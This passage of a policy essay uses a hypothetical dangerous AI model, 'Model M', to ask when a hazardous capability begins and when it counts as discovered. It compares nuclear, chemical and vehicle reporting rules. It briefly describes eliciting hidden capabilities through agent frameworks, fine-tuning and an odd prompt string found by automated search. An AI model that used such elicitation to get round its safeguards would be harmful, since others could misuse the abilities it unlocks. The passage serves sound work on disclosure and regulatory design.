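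The developer itself may also make a tool usable. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts its customers can send each hour. Agent tools that used to stall within minutes now work, and people use them for a campaign to destabilise a small country. The hazard condition would begin when the company raised the limit, even if the model's weights had not changed.

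**Fine-tuning of openly released weights** is harder to classify. Suppose M's developer had openly released the weights on 1 March, and on 5 May someone fine-tuned a copy so that it could do the task. The copy has different weights, and Harding and Sharadin count it as a different model. But they add that if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

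The onset date should depend on what the fine-tuning needed. If it cost a few hundred dollars and used data that was already public, anyone could have done it on the first day, so the condition began on 1 March. If it needed a large body of specialist data that first appeared on 5 May, the condition began on that date, and much of the danger came from the data. The condition does not end on 15 September in either case, because people keep their downloaded copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan because restrictions on those models are largely unenforceable.

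With **a much larger computing budget**, the only change to the elicitation is that M runs for longer. If the task takes 50 million tokens and the service allowed that many in March, an attempt might have cost about $10, the average AISI found at that budget. Almost anyone could have paid that, so the condition began on 1 March, even though the developer's tests stopped at 2 million tokens.

The condition could begin later for a more expensive task. In its work with AISI, Irregular proposed a useful measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and one in 20 works, so a success costs $20,000 on average. The developer then halves its prices on 1 June. If the regulator's concern is attackers who can spend up to $10,000, the condition began on 1 June. When the developer finds the misuse of 10 May in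 its logs, it will have to reconsider the $10,000 limit. Perhaps the attacker got lucky with one cheap attempt. But if the logs show that the attacker was willing to spend $20,000, the limit was too low, and the date should move back to 1 March, when a success already cost that much.

The last version involves **a change in the world**. M could always recover passwords protected by a certain outdated method, and its developer knew this, but nobody used the method for anything important. On 1 May, a water company connected a control system that used it to the internet. M had had this ability since release, and the way of eliciting it was always available, but the hazard condition began on 1 May and lasted 137 days. This may not be a capability discovery, since the developer already knew what M could do and was wrong only about whether it mattered.

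| Version of M | Onset date | Days until access was restricted |
|---|---|---|
| A plain prompt always worked | 1 March | 198 |
| Agent framework published on 20 April | 20 April | 148 |
| Open weights, cheap fine-tuning with public data | 1 March | 198, and continuing |
| Open weights, fine-tuning with data published on 5 May | 5 May | 133, and continuing |
| Larger budget, affordable at release | 1 March | 198 |
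| Larger budget, affordable from 1 June | 1 June, unless the misuse shows the limit was too low | 106 |
| Water company goes online on 1 May | 1 May | 137 |

The capability was fully there all along only in the versions with a plain prompt and an affordable budget. The version with cheap fine-tuning comes close, because everyone had the ingredients from the first day, but someone still had to combine them. In the versions with the framework and the water company, M may have had the relevant disposition on 1 March, but it was not yet a danger to anyone. These versions fit O'Brien and colleagues' phrase about continued availability becoming dangerous.

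### A rule for the onset date

The variants suggest a rule. The hazardous condition begins on the first day when three things are true together:

- people outside the developer's control can use the model, and no safeguard reliably blocks the task;
- a person with the skill and money that the regulator has in mind can obtain elicitation that makes the model do the task reliably;
- success at the task could cause serious harm in the world as it is on that day.

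If each of these stays true once it has become true, the onset date is simply the latest of the three starting dates:

onset = max(access, elicitation, harm)

In the agent framework case, people had access from 1 March, the elicitation became available on 20 April, and success could have caused harm all along, so the hazard began on 20 April. The formula does not use the date of discovery.

To apply the rule, the developer must keep the released version and records of how its service worked. It can then rerun M with only the tools, prices and usage limits that existed on a chosen date. If M succeeds with what people had on 1 March, the condition began at release, but if it succeeds only with software from April, the condition began in April. A confirmed misuse also sets a latest possible onset date, because the condition must have existed by the day someone exploited it. The developer of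 M learns this only on 12 October, so it should be able to correct an onset date it has already reported.

Often the evidence will not settle whether the capability was there all along. US nuclear regulators face a similar problem when equipment fails a test and nobody knows when it broke. For AI models, the best default is probably the date the public got access. A later date requires a particular change, such as a new tool or a price cut, which usually leaves dated records that the developer can produce. The default will sometimes exaggerate how long people were exposed. In the framework version, the developer would search an extra 50 days of logs for misuse that could not have happened. Using the discovery date instead would risk missing the misuse in May, which seems a much worse mistake.

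### Where the rule gives no clear answer

Under this rule, the date the condition began depends on which user the regulator considers. A well-funded team might have built its own agent framework in March, so for that team the condition began at release. For an amateur, it began when the framework became public on 20 April. Both dates are valid, so the regulator has to decide in advance whose abilities count. It could reasonably ask for both dates if the task is dangerous enough for even one skilled group to matter.

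Whether the capability was there all along also depends on what counts as doing the task reliably. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to one problem, and in their main results counted any right answer as success. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of their benchmarks. One right answer among many may be enough for someone breaking into a computer, who can discard the failures, but of little use to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability should vary with the task, and that for some harmful outputs a single success may be worrying. If tools or prices improve gradually, a stricter standard can delay the onset date by months.

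The three conditions can hold intermittently. If a filter blocks the task in April, fails for a week in May and then works until it fails again in July, M has two separate periods of exposure. A form with space for only one onset date would lose this information or make the exposure look longer than it was.

The hardest case is a prompt that anyone could have typed but nobody knew. Suppose M does the task only when the request includes a strange string of characters, which the researcher found in August through automated search. Finding the string is part of the elicitation, so the effort it took should count. The condition began on 1 March if the search method was public in March and took little effort to run, or in July if someone invented the method then.

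That works less well if the researcher thought of a clever way to phrase the request. Nobody can say how likely another person was to think of it in March, and rerunning the old version of M won't help because the testers now know what to type. Until 12 October, the developer could honestly report only that the condition began between 1 March and 20 August. If the logs then showed that the person who misused M in May had used the same phrasing, the range would shrink to the 70 days between 1 March and 10 May.

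## How nuclear regulation reports a condition found late

For more than forty years, US nuclear regulators have dealt with conditions found late. A nuclear plant has many pumps, valves and generators that sit idle until an emergency, so its owner may learn that one of them would not have worked for the past month, or at any time since construction. Federal rules set out what the owner must report and how soon, and official guidance covers how to date the start of the fault.

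The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the basic form of these rules in 1983, partly in response to the accident at Three Mile Island, and amended them heavily in 2000. Section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) covers urgent telephone notices, and section 50.73 covers written reports. Both apply to licensees, the companies that hold operating licences for power reactors.

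The NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026) lists several amendments to Parts 21 and 50 in 2026, and more may soon follow. According to the NRC, an executive order of May 2025 requires a wholesale revision of its regulations, and Power Magazine reported that a proposal issued in July 2026 would amend Part 50, which contains both sections. The scheme as it stood in late 2024 is still probably the most developed treatment of the problem in any industry.

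### What licensees must report

Licensees must report "any event or condition" that seriously degrades the plant or its principal safety barriers, or that puts the plant in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety. An unanalyzed condition is a state that the plant's safety analysis did not cover. It can exist without an accident, a leak or a breakdown. If engineers rereading old drawings find that one fire could disable both sets of equipment for shutting down the reactor, the plant has been in a reportable condition for as long as it has had that layout.

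The rules do not define "significantly". When a commenter objected to this, the NRC replied in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) that its examples supply the meaning. One example is gas or steam pockets that could stop a cooling system from removing heat from the reactor core. Small pockets that an earlier analysis found harmless do not count. Another example is missing fire barriers, but only if no set of shutdown equipment is properly protected without them.

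The NRC has also excluded trivial combinations of faults since 1983. A plant usually has a few components out of service for tests or repairs, and two may be out at the same time. This is technically an unanalyzed condition, but the licensee has to report it only if the components are functionally related or the combination significantly compromises safety. A regulator of AI models would need a similar exclusion, since every large model can do many things its developer never tested.

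When an unanalyzed condition meets the test, the company must notify the NRC by telephone within eight hours, unless a shorter deadline applies, such as the one-hour limit for declared emergencies. The NRC chose eight hours for problems on which it might need to act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection. The company must also submit a written report within 60 days of discovery. In 2000, the NRC extended this deadline from 30 days so that companies could finish tracing root causes and would have fewer reports to correct.

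Licensees generally have to report a condition only if it existed at some point in the three years before discovery. It does not matter when the condition began, so a defect from construction that is still present is reportable decades later. Most commenters on the 2000 amendments wanted a two-year limit, which would cover one refuelling cycle. They argued that searching old records took a lot of effort for little safety benefit. The NRC kept three years because its performance indicators cover that period and it expected that licensees would rarely need to search the extra year.

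The telephone notice lets the NRC act, while the written report helps it study trends and find problems that other plants may share. For this reason, another reporting criterion, which covers conditions that could have stopped a safety system from doing its job, treats the two differently. If the condition no longer exists when the licensee discovers it, the licensee doesn't have to telephone but must still submit the written report. The reports also feed the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates how much danger a condition posed, as it did for the corroded reactor lid found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002.

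### When the condition began

Section 50.73 also requires a written report of any condition that the plant's technical specifications prohibited. The specifications are operating limits in the plant's licence. They allow important equipment to be out of service for a fixed time, after which operators must shut the reactor down or take other precautions. Licensees often don't know when a component broke, which they need to know to determine whether it was out of service for longer than allowed.

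The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022, Revision 3, 2013) uses two presumptions to date a fault found during a test. If the test was done on time, the licensee assumes that the fault began when it was discovered. If the test was late, the licensee assumes that the fault began when the test was due. Firm evidence, such as the equipment's history or the cause of the failure, overrides either assumption.

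The presumptions keep routine equipment faults, which scheduled tests reveal and workers repair, out of the reporting system. If each fault were instead presumed to have begun just after the previous test, many would exceed their time limits and need a report. A company that tests late cannot rely on the presumptions.

In one of the guidelines' examples, a scheduled 30-day test shows that a standby component does not work. The plant's limit for having this component out of order is seven days, plus eight hours to shut down the reactor. Without more evidence, the licensee would assume that the component had just failed, and would have nothing to report if it made the repair in time. But a review shows that workers assembled the component wrongly during maintenance 30 days earlier, and that the test they ran afterwards was not good enough to reveal the mistake. This is firm evidence that the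 component was out of order for all 30 days, or 720 hours against a limit of 176, so the licensee must report it.

In another example, the panel that supplies current to an emergency diesel generator's magnets has lacked earthquake restraints since the plant was built, because of a mistake in design, analysis or construction. The generator counts as inoperable, even if it has started at every test, because it could not do its job during and after the earthquake that the plant must be designed to withstand. The licensee must report the condition even though no earthquake has happened, because it has lasted far longer than the technical specifications allow.

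The presumptions about test dates don't apply to the generator case. The guidelines note that design and analysis faults are long-lasting, so the only question is whether the equipment could have performed its intended function. Engineers may answer this through analysis alone. In a related example, a design review shows that a loss of outside power could, through a chain of effects, cause two feedwater pumps to overheat and switch off. Nobody has seen this happen, but the licensee has to report the condition because the pumps were inoperable for longer than allowed.

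Test results can also arrive long after the test. A plant sends charcoal from an air filter to a laboratory on day 1 and learns on day 20 that the charcoal does not meet the standard. The guidelines treat the filter as having been inoperable for at least 20 days, longer than the seven days and six hours allowed.

If M could do the task from release, it is much more like the generator panel than a worn valve. The presumption for timely tests suits equipment that wears out rather than fixed weights. Applying it to M would date the condition to the researcher's success on 20 August, cut the exposure time from 198 days to 26, and exclude the misuse on 10 May. The developer's records of the weights, together with a successful rerun using March's tools and prices, would be the firm evidence of an earlier start that NRC asks for.

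The presumption for late tests could be more useful when M's danger depends on outside tools and nobody can say when those tools became good enough. If the developer had promised to retest M with current tools by 1 June but had not done so, a regulator could count the condition from 1 June, 80 days before the researcher found it. The earlier default, the date of public access, would be more cautious, but using the missed test date would at least give developers a reason to test on schedule.

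### Requirements that change before discovery

A licensee need not report a past breach of the technical specifications if the NRC changed them to allow the condition before anyone discovered the breach. The NRC added this exception in 2000 after a commenter pointed out that many plants were moving to improved standard specifications and would otherwise have to check old events against requirements that no longer applied. The NRC agreed that such a breach would have little or no significance, because a later review had found the condition acceptable.

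This would matter in M's case if the threshold changed. Suppose the developer decides on 1 August that M's task is no longer dangerous enough to count, perhaps because most of the likely targets have installed a fix. Under an equivalent exception, the researcher's finding on 20 August would need no report, even though M was publicly available for five months while the old threshold applied.

The exception is reasonable for nuclear plants because a licensee cannot change its technical specifications without NRC approval. An AI developer often writes its own thresholds. If raising a threshold also cancelled the duty to report, a developer that suspected a problem would have a strong reason to raise it before investigating further. The nuclear exception also covers only breaches of the technical specifications. A licensee must still report an unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded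 safety.

### The dispute over discovery

The reporting deadline usually runs from discovery, so companies and regulators have argued for decades about what counts as discovery. The NRC's *Event Reporting Guidelines; Availability of Report* (1998) describes an early dispute in which some commenters wanted the 30-day deadline for written reports to allow for management or engineering review. One suggestion was to start the 30 days when someone at the plant recognises that a reportable event has occurred, or when the company determines that an existing condition is reportable.

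NRC staff refused to allow time for review and kept the definition in use since 1984, because the change could make due dates open-ended. A company could then take six months to decide whether a condition was reportable and still meet a 30-day deadline.

The 2013 guidelines illustrate the staff's position with the example of a technician who sees a problem before an engineer or supervisor can review it. The 60-day clock starts when the technician sees the problem. But the guidelines allow for existing conditions that nobody had recognised before, since the company may need to evaluate one to find out whether it is reportable. The speed of the evaluation should suit the issue's safety significance. The company must act, and report if appropriate, once it no longer has a reasonable expectation that the equipment works or once significant doubts arise.

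This allowance gave companies part of what they had asked for in the 1990s. Doubling the deadline for written reports to 60 days also helped, since commenters on the 2000 amendments said the extra time would let them complete engineering evaluations. The eight-hour telephone notice remained a problem because it left very little time to analyse an unfamiliar fault, and under the 2013 text, companies that were unsure should report.

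The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, petitioned the NRC in 2018 to change the rule on immediate notices. The agency began work on an amendment and meanwhile issued new guidance, Supplement 2 to NUREG-1022, in September 2024. The supplement covers only degraded and unanalyzed conditions. If the condition is obvious, discovery is still the moment when it occurs or when someone finds that it has. But if the company needs an evaluation to tell whether a reportable condition exists, discovery is now the moment when it completes the evaluation that supports the conclusion that one does.

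If an initial analysis suggests that the equipment works and a later one shows that it does not, discovery is also the moment when the later analysis reaches its conclusion. The NRC's reason is that starting the clock earlier may lead companies to file more false alarms that they later retract, which wastes their time and the agency's. The agency says it examined data on retracted notices, but the supplement gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the problem was.

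The 2013 text and the 2024 supplement treat the same false alarm differently. Tests on used fuel at a plant that had shut down appeared to show four confirmed leaks and twelve possible ones. The licensee telephoned the NRC because the damage seemed widespread. Further tests found no additional leaks and traced the odd readings to radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. According to the 2013 text, the licensee was right to call and to retract the notice afterwards. According to the 2024 supplement, it did not need to call, because it had not finished its analysis. The supplement also leaves out the 2013 advice to report when in doubt.

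The argument about false alarms is stronger for the telephone notice than for the written report, since 60 days is usually enough for an evaluation, but the supplement delays both. It says the evaluation should suit the potential safety significance of the issue but sets no limit on how long the evaluation can take, so the 1998 worry about open-ended deadlines still applies. Retractions also have some value. Under the 2013 guidelines, a withdrawn telephone notice stays in the NRC's database alongside the retraction, so the agency can see what worried the company and why it changed its mind.

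The 2024 definition would make a large difference in M's case. Suppose the outside researcher tells the developer about the result on 20 August. If that is treated like the technician seeing a problem, the regulator hears within eight hours. If the developer needs to evaluate the claim first, the regulator may not hear until 15 September, 26 days later. The developer also restricts access that day, so the regulator would have had no chance to ask for an earlier restriction or warn likely targets while the public was still exposed.

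The developer could fairly reply that people often claim to have made a model do something dangerous, and that some of these claims are wrong, for instance because the prompt already contained the answer. A duty to telephone a regulator about each claim could produce far more retractions than fuel tests do. But a claim that comes with a working demonstration on several new targets may need no further evaluation, in which case the reporting period would begin at once even under the 2024 definition.

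### Suppliers and their deadlines

Part 21 of 10 CFR covers licensees and suppliers of "basic components", the parts on which a plant's safety depends. As it stood in 2024, it required a supplier to evaluate any departure from a part's technical requirements that might create a substantial safety hazard. Part 21 defines discovery as the completion of the document that first identifies such a departure. Discovery therefore comes after a technician first notices the problem but before the evaluation ends.

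The supplier then has 60 days to finish its evaluation. If it cannot, it must send the NRC an interim report within that time, describing the problem and giving a completion date for the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a substantial safety hazard, staff have five working days to inform a director or responsible officer. That person must notify the NRC within two days of being told, and in writing within 30. A supplier that lacks the means to evaluate the problem must tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it themselves.

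Part 21 therefore gives companies time to investigate without leaving the deadline open. One weakness is that slow documentation also postpones the discovery date. The table compares the three approaches for M, assuming the developer hears from the researcher on 20 August and documents the finding the same day.

| When discovery happens | Discovery date | First notice due | Written report due |
|---|---|---|---|
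| Someone sees the problem | 20 August | Within 8 hours | 19 October |
| The company completes its evaluation | 15 September | Within 8 hours | 14 November |
| The company first documents the problem (Part 21) | 20 August | About 24 September | About 22 October |

The first notice can come as late as nine days after the developer confirms the result, because the rule allows five working days to tell an officer and two more to tell the regulator. That is slow for a model on public sale. But an AI developer is often more like a supplier than a plant owner. Other companies build its model into their own products, and it may not know what tools they have connected or who uses those products. The duty to inform customers would be useful here, since a customer could check its own logs or switch off a risky feature.

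### Companies that would rather not know

A definition based on completed evaluations gives a company a reason not to complete them. Section 50.9 of 10 CFR partly addresses this problem. It requires a licensee to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information that has a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires a report. When the NRC adopted the rule in 1987, it said that a licensee "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant". The NRC repeated this in its 2013 guidelines and explained that a licensee's actions, such as steps to evaluate the information, can show that it considered the information significant.

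The same test would be easy to apply to M. If the developer moved twenty engineers onto the researcher's finding on 21 August and began drafting new restrictions, it evidently thought the finding was significant, even though it did not formally confirm the finding until 15 September. A regulator could establish this from staff records and messages without judging the technical question.

Section 50.9 does much less about a company that never looks for problems. Nuclear plants' technical specifications guard against this by requiring tests at fixed intervals, and a missed test counts against the licensee. Without a similar schedule for released models, a developer could avoid discovering M's ability by assigning its testers to the next model. M's developer learned of the problem only because an outsider looked for it.

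### The cost of asking for too much

Before 2000, licensees also had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis, meaning the functions that the plant's equipment must perform and the limits within which it must perform them. This reporting criterion was broad, and there were long arguments about what it covered. In 1998, NRC staff held that a plant that ran for an extended period without suitable backup in its emergency cooling system was outside its design basis. Some utilities objected that they would have to telephone within one hour about problems they already reported in writing. Two commenters wanted the criterion to apply only when the plant as a whole was outside the limits for its main barriers against radiation.

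The NRC removed the criterion in 2000. Travers (2000), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, told the agency's commissioners that the criterion sometimes led to reports of events with little safety significance. Serious cases would still be reportable, for example as unanalyzed conditions that significantly degraded safety or as breaches of the technical specifications.

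NRC staff had worried that deleting the criterion would lose some useful reports, and had proposed a new one for degraded components. It would have required licensees to report a component whose ability to do its safety job was significantly degraded, if the same problem could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant. Most commenters strongly objected. They said that existing criteria already covered anything serious, that the wording was unclear, and that they would have to screen every failure of a single component to see whether it qualified.

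The NRC kept the idea but narrowed it. The final criterion covers a single cause that could have prevented two or more sets of equipment in different systems from performing safety functions. It excludes normal wear and dependencies expected in the approved design, such as two systems sharing a power supply. In one NRC example, a valve stem is cracked three-quarters of the way through because someone installed a stem of unsuitable material years earlier. A similar valve in another system has a stem of the same material. The licensee must report this if engineers judge that the material could reasonably have been expected to stop both valves from working.

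The NRC estimated that its reporting rules had required about 700 hours of work per reactor each year. It expected the amendments as a whole to cut that by 132 hours, or nearly a fifth, after about 200 hours of one-time work to implement them. On these figures, the hours saved would offset the implementation work in about a year and a half. The estimate does not include how many useful reports the NRC lost, which would be much harder to measure.

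An AI rule that covered every unexpected ability would probably be dropped, as the design-basis criterion was, because models often surprise their developers and most of the surprises are harmless. The criterion on single causes looks more promising. If one weak evaluation had cleared M and three other models, the developer would report the shared cause, and a regulator would learn about all four models from one report. The developer would have to report only those weaknesses in its tests that could have hidden a serious danger in more than one model.

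### The safety analysis behind the rules

The nuclear rules work because each plant has a detailed account of what it should be able to withstand. A company that wants to operate a reactor submits this account, called a safety analysis, to the NRC, which reviews it before granting a licence. The analysis describes the plant's equipment and the accidents the plant must survive, and the technical specifications turn parts of the analysis into limits that operators can check. When someone finds a missing restraint or a pocket of gas, engineers can determine whether the analysis covered it.

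Each of the worked examples depends on such a comparison. The standby component was reportable because it was out of order for longer than seven days and eight hours, and the generator because the plant had to withstand a particular earthquake. Under Part 21, too, a supplier can identify a departure only if somebody has specified what the part should be. Even with this documentation, the NRC and the industry spent years disagreeing about which conditions were outside the design basis.

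AI developers in the United States have no licensed safety analysis of this kind. M's developer tested the model on one dangerous task and judged that M could not do it. No regulator approved that judgement or set how many days the public could safely have access to a model with that ability. Nor did anyone agree in advance on which tools and how much computing the developer had to consider. Without a licensed analysis, people can read "unanalyzed" to cover almost anything a user might ask M to do, or nothing.

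As a partial substitute, the developer could file a written claim before release, for example that M cannot do the task with any publicly available tool and a budget of 50 million tokens. The researcher's result would either contradict the claim or fall outside it, and it would be useful to know which. But developers who write these claims themselves have a reason to keep them narrow. A developer that had claimed only that M failed the task under the conditions of its own tests could truthfully say on 20 August that nothing had contradicted its analysis, because the researcher had used different conditions.

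## Discovery as the reportable event

A regulator can require a developer to report a model's dangerous ability once somebody finds it, even if there is no licensed safety analysis to compare the model against. For Model M, the duty to report would begin between 20 August and 15 September, depending on what counts as finding the ability.

The main argument for this rule is that a developer cannot report a condition it doesn't know about. If the deadline ran from 1 March, when M's condition began, the developer would have broken the rule within days without knowing there was anything to report. Discovery also tends to leave a dated record, such as an email or a test log, whereas the onset date may take weeks of reruns to establish and may still be known only as a range.

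Discovery is also the first moment anyone can warn others. The misuse happened earlier, in May, but the developer did not find it until October. A notice on 20 August would have come 26 days before public access ended.

### Two laws that start from knowledge

US chemicals law already has a rule of this kind. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in force since January 1977, applies to companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals. If a company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, it must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows that the agency already has the information. A worrying result in rats can be enough, even if nobody has fallen ill. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of answers to common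 questions, includes preliminary results in the information that companies must report.

In 1978, EPA interpreted "immediately" as 15 working days. It extended this to 30 calendar days in guidance published in the Federal Register (2003), after companies asked for more time. Under a separate procedure for emergencies such as dangerous spills, the company telephones at once. EPA therefore already sets one deadline for reporting the discovery that a chemical is dangerous and another for reporting an accident with it.

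The agency also varies how much evidence of exposure it wants. If a swallowed dose of less than 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals in a test, the company should report the result regardless of how many people come into contact with the chemical. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, the company should consider exposure, and above 500 it need not report. For cancer, birth defects and other very serious effects, EPA presumes exposure because the chemical is on the market.

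An AI rule could use a similar scale. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, public access to it would be reason enough to report. For a less dangerous ability, the developer would also consider how many users could realistically get the model to use it.

US vehicle makers have a shorter deadline, but it starts later. Section 573.6 of *49 C.F.R. Part 573* requires them to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after it "has been determined to be safety related". Either the manufacturer or the head of NHTSA can make that determination. The first report can omit some details if the manufacturer does not have them yet. The rules cover vehicles that have left the manufacturer's direct control (NHTSA, 2020), which is roughly the position of an AI model after release.

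*FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), a letter from NHTSA, responds to International Harvester's request for 15 days instead of five. But the company still wanted to count the days from its determination, and a manufacturer has considerable control over when it makes one.

### How General Motors delayed a determination

General Motors (GM) fitted some of its small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could turn it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and power steering, and could stop the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM engineers knew by 2005 that drivers could switch off a moving car by accident, but the company treated this as a customer convenience problem, not a safety problem. In 2006, an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which later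 made it harder for GM's investigators to see why the older cars were worse.

A GM committee decided on 31 January 2014 to recall the cars, and the company notified NHTSA on 7 February. GM met the deadline of five working days if those days are counted from the committee's decision.

The authorities did not accept that starting date. GM admitted in a May 2014 consent order with NHTSA that it had reported the defect late, and it paid a $35 million penalty. In a $900 million settlement with the Department of Justice in 2015, it admitted that some staff had known the switch was a safety defect by about spring 2012, roughly 20 months before GM told the regulator. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

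The penalties show that a regulator can look beyond a company's formal decision, but it did so here only after drivers had gone 20 months without a warning. M's developer could cause a similar but shorter delay. Its declaration of 30 September looks most like a formal determination. Five working days later is 7 October (taking the year as 2026), so the regulator would hear 48 days after the researcher's success and 22 days after the developer restricted access.

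Reporting under Section 8(e) is harder to delay in this way because the duty depends on what the evidence supports, which a regulator can judge from the company's files. A company can still argue that the evidence was weak, but it cannot postpone the deadline by leaving the question off a committee's agenda.

### Whose knowledge counts

The researcher who first learns of M's ability does not work for the developer, so a rule has to settle whether the researcher's knowledge starts the deadline. It would not under section 8(e). EPA says that contractors and independent laboratories have no duty to report unless they handle the chemicals commercially themselves, and that the duty falls on their clients. Outsiders can volunteer what they know through a "For Your Information" category, which unions, universities and private citizens, among others, have used since 1977, according to EPA's *Reporting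 a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice*.

It seems reasonable to copy this for AI. A legal duty on every outside researcher would be hard to enforce and might put people off testing models. But if the deadline starts only when the developer hears of a discovery, outsiders need a way to reach the developer. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) found that outsiders often lacked a clear one. Contracted testers may have signed non-disclosure agreements, and confirming a capability could be illegal, for example if it meant making a controlled substance. People without a channel they trust may publish what they found. The paper recommends that developers set up a route for capability reports, with staff to assess them and published response times.

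Information held by a company's employees may not reach the people who make decisions. The Federal Register guidance addresses this by treating the company as having any information obtained by an officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance of that information". Under this standard, if an engineer at M's developer reads the researcher's email on 20 August and understands it, the developer has the information on that date, even if its head of safety is on holiday until September.

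Employees also have a personal duty to report under section 8(e). If the company sets up an internal reporting procedure and tells staff about it, an employee can meet this duty by passing the information on to the company. The company must then tell the employee in writing whether it reported the information to EPA and, if it did not, remind the employee of the right to go to EPA directly. The company officials in charge remain personally liable. A similar arrangement would suit AI developers well, since the employee who first sees a problem is often not the one who decides how to respond.

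M's logs are a harder case because they contained evidence of the misuse from 10 May, but nobody read it until October. EPA says that section 8(e) covers information a company possesses or has obtained and does not require it to search for more. It adds that a company "knows" whatever a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know. If M's developer stored millions of conversations that nobody had reason to open, it probably did not know about the misuse in May. If its monitoring software flagged the conversation and staff ignored the alert, a regulator could fairly say that it knew, which would move the discovery date from day 172 back to about day 70.

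### How sure the developer must be

The researcher could be wrong, so the developer will want to check before it reports. The three nuclear definitions of discovery (first sighting, completed documentation and completed evaluation) allow different amounts of checking.

To see how the definitions differ, suppose the researcher writes to the developer on 20 August and the developer's staff finish documenting the claim on 31 August. For each definition, the table applies both EPA's 30-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline that O'Brien and colleagues cite from a US law on reporting cyber incidents.

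| Definition of discovery | Discovery date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sighting | 20 August (day 172) | 23 August | 19 September |
| Completed documentation | 31 August (day 183) | 3 September | 30 September |
| Completed evaluation | 15 September (day 198) | 18 September | 15 October |

With a 30-day deadline, the choice of definition hardly matters for prevention, because every due date falls after the developer restricts access on 15 September. It matters a great deal with a 72-hour deadline, because the report to the regulator is due 23 days before the restriction if the deadline runs from the first sighting, 12 days before if it runs from the documentation, and three days after if it runs from the evaluation.

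A 30-day limit is too long for a model that anyone can already use. It may suit chemicals, where the evidence often comes from long animal studies and further harm may take years to develop.

A short deadline produces more false alarms, as it does with the nuclear telephone notices. EPA's wording would exclude the weakest claims because it requires evidence that reasonably supports the conclusion. For other claims, the developer could send a brief notice within 72 hours calling the claim unconfirmed, and correct or withdraw the notice later.

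Companies under section 8(e) already report in stages. After a first notice, they have 30 days to send new information, so on the same terms M's developer would have until 11 November to report the misuse it found on 12 October. EPA estimated in 2003 that companies spent an average of 27 hours on an initial notice and five on a follow-up. An AI report might take longer, but if the work were at all comparable, hearing about M three weeks earlier would justify a few mistaken notices.

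### The incentive not to look

A duty that begins with knowledge gives a company a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to retest an old model. The retest costs C and has a probability p of finding a dangerous ability. Finding it is worth B to the developer, perhaps because it can fix the problem before someone sues. If it must then file a report that costs it R, in staff time, lost sales and bad publicity, the retest is worthwhile only if

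p(B − R) > C

Suppose a retest costs $200,000, the chance of finding something is 5% and a find is worth $5 million. Without a duty to report, the expected benefit is $250,000, so the developer runs the test. If the developer must report a find and the report costs $2 million, the expected benefit falls to $150,000, which is less than the cost of the retest, so the developer is better off not running it. The rule has then made the public less safe, because a developer that would have found and quietly fixed the problem no longer looks for it.

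EPA addresses part of this problem by saying that neither negligence nor "intentional avoidance of information" releases a company from its duty. Under that rule, M's developer could not avoid its duty by refusing to open the researcher's email. But EPA does not require a company to look for information, and a company that never runs a test has no result to avoid. The nuclear rule against avoiding a report by never "finding" information to be significant has the same limit.

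A regulator can also change the amounts in the formula. It could lower R by promising not to penalise developers who report promptly. It could fine a developer when an outsider finds something that a routine retest would have shown. Or it could remove the developer's choice by requiring retests at fixed intervals, as nuclear regulators do. Required retests seem the most dependable of these. A developer could still run them badly, but a fine depends on an outsider happening to look.

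EPA has tried limiting the penalties. In 1991, it invited companies to search their own files for information they should already have reported under section 8(e). It published a schedule of fines in advance and capped each company's total, so that companies could work out the most they might owe before searching thoroughly.

Companies deciding whether to join the program asked which cases of environmental contamination counted, and EPA suspended that part of its guidance to rewrite it. Because the new guidance was going to be so different, applying it to old files made little sense, and EPA ended the program in 1996 after covering only studies of chemicals' effects. A similar amnesty could encourage AI developers to retest old models, but the regulator would need to say which abilities count before the amnesty starts. Retesting a model is also harder than searching files, which already contain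 the information.

### Warning defenders without warning attackers

Another objection is that people may learn from a report how to do harm. If the regulator announces on 23 August that M can carry out the dangerous task, anyone who wants to try it will know which model to use.

According to the Federal Register guidance, chemicals law lets EPA publish health and safety information from a section 8(e) notice even if the company claims that it is confidential, but does not authorise EPA to release details of the manufacturing process. A report on M could similarly give the task and the success rate to a wide group and restrict the elicitation method to people who need it. Restricting the method would be less protective than it is for chemicals, because someone who learns that a public model can do a task may be able to work out the method by experimenting.

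O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose keeping the whole report private at first. Their scheme, based on interviews with 66 experts, adapts a cybersecurity practice in which people who find a software flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. The scheme covers dual-use capabilities, which they define, following a 2023 US executive order, as high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

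The process starts with a finder, who may be a developer's own tester, a contracted evaluator, a government team or an independent researcher. The finder reports to the developer and to a coordinator, preferably an office within the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and which field it belongs to. The paper estimates that such an office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them initially from five to ten companies.

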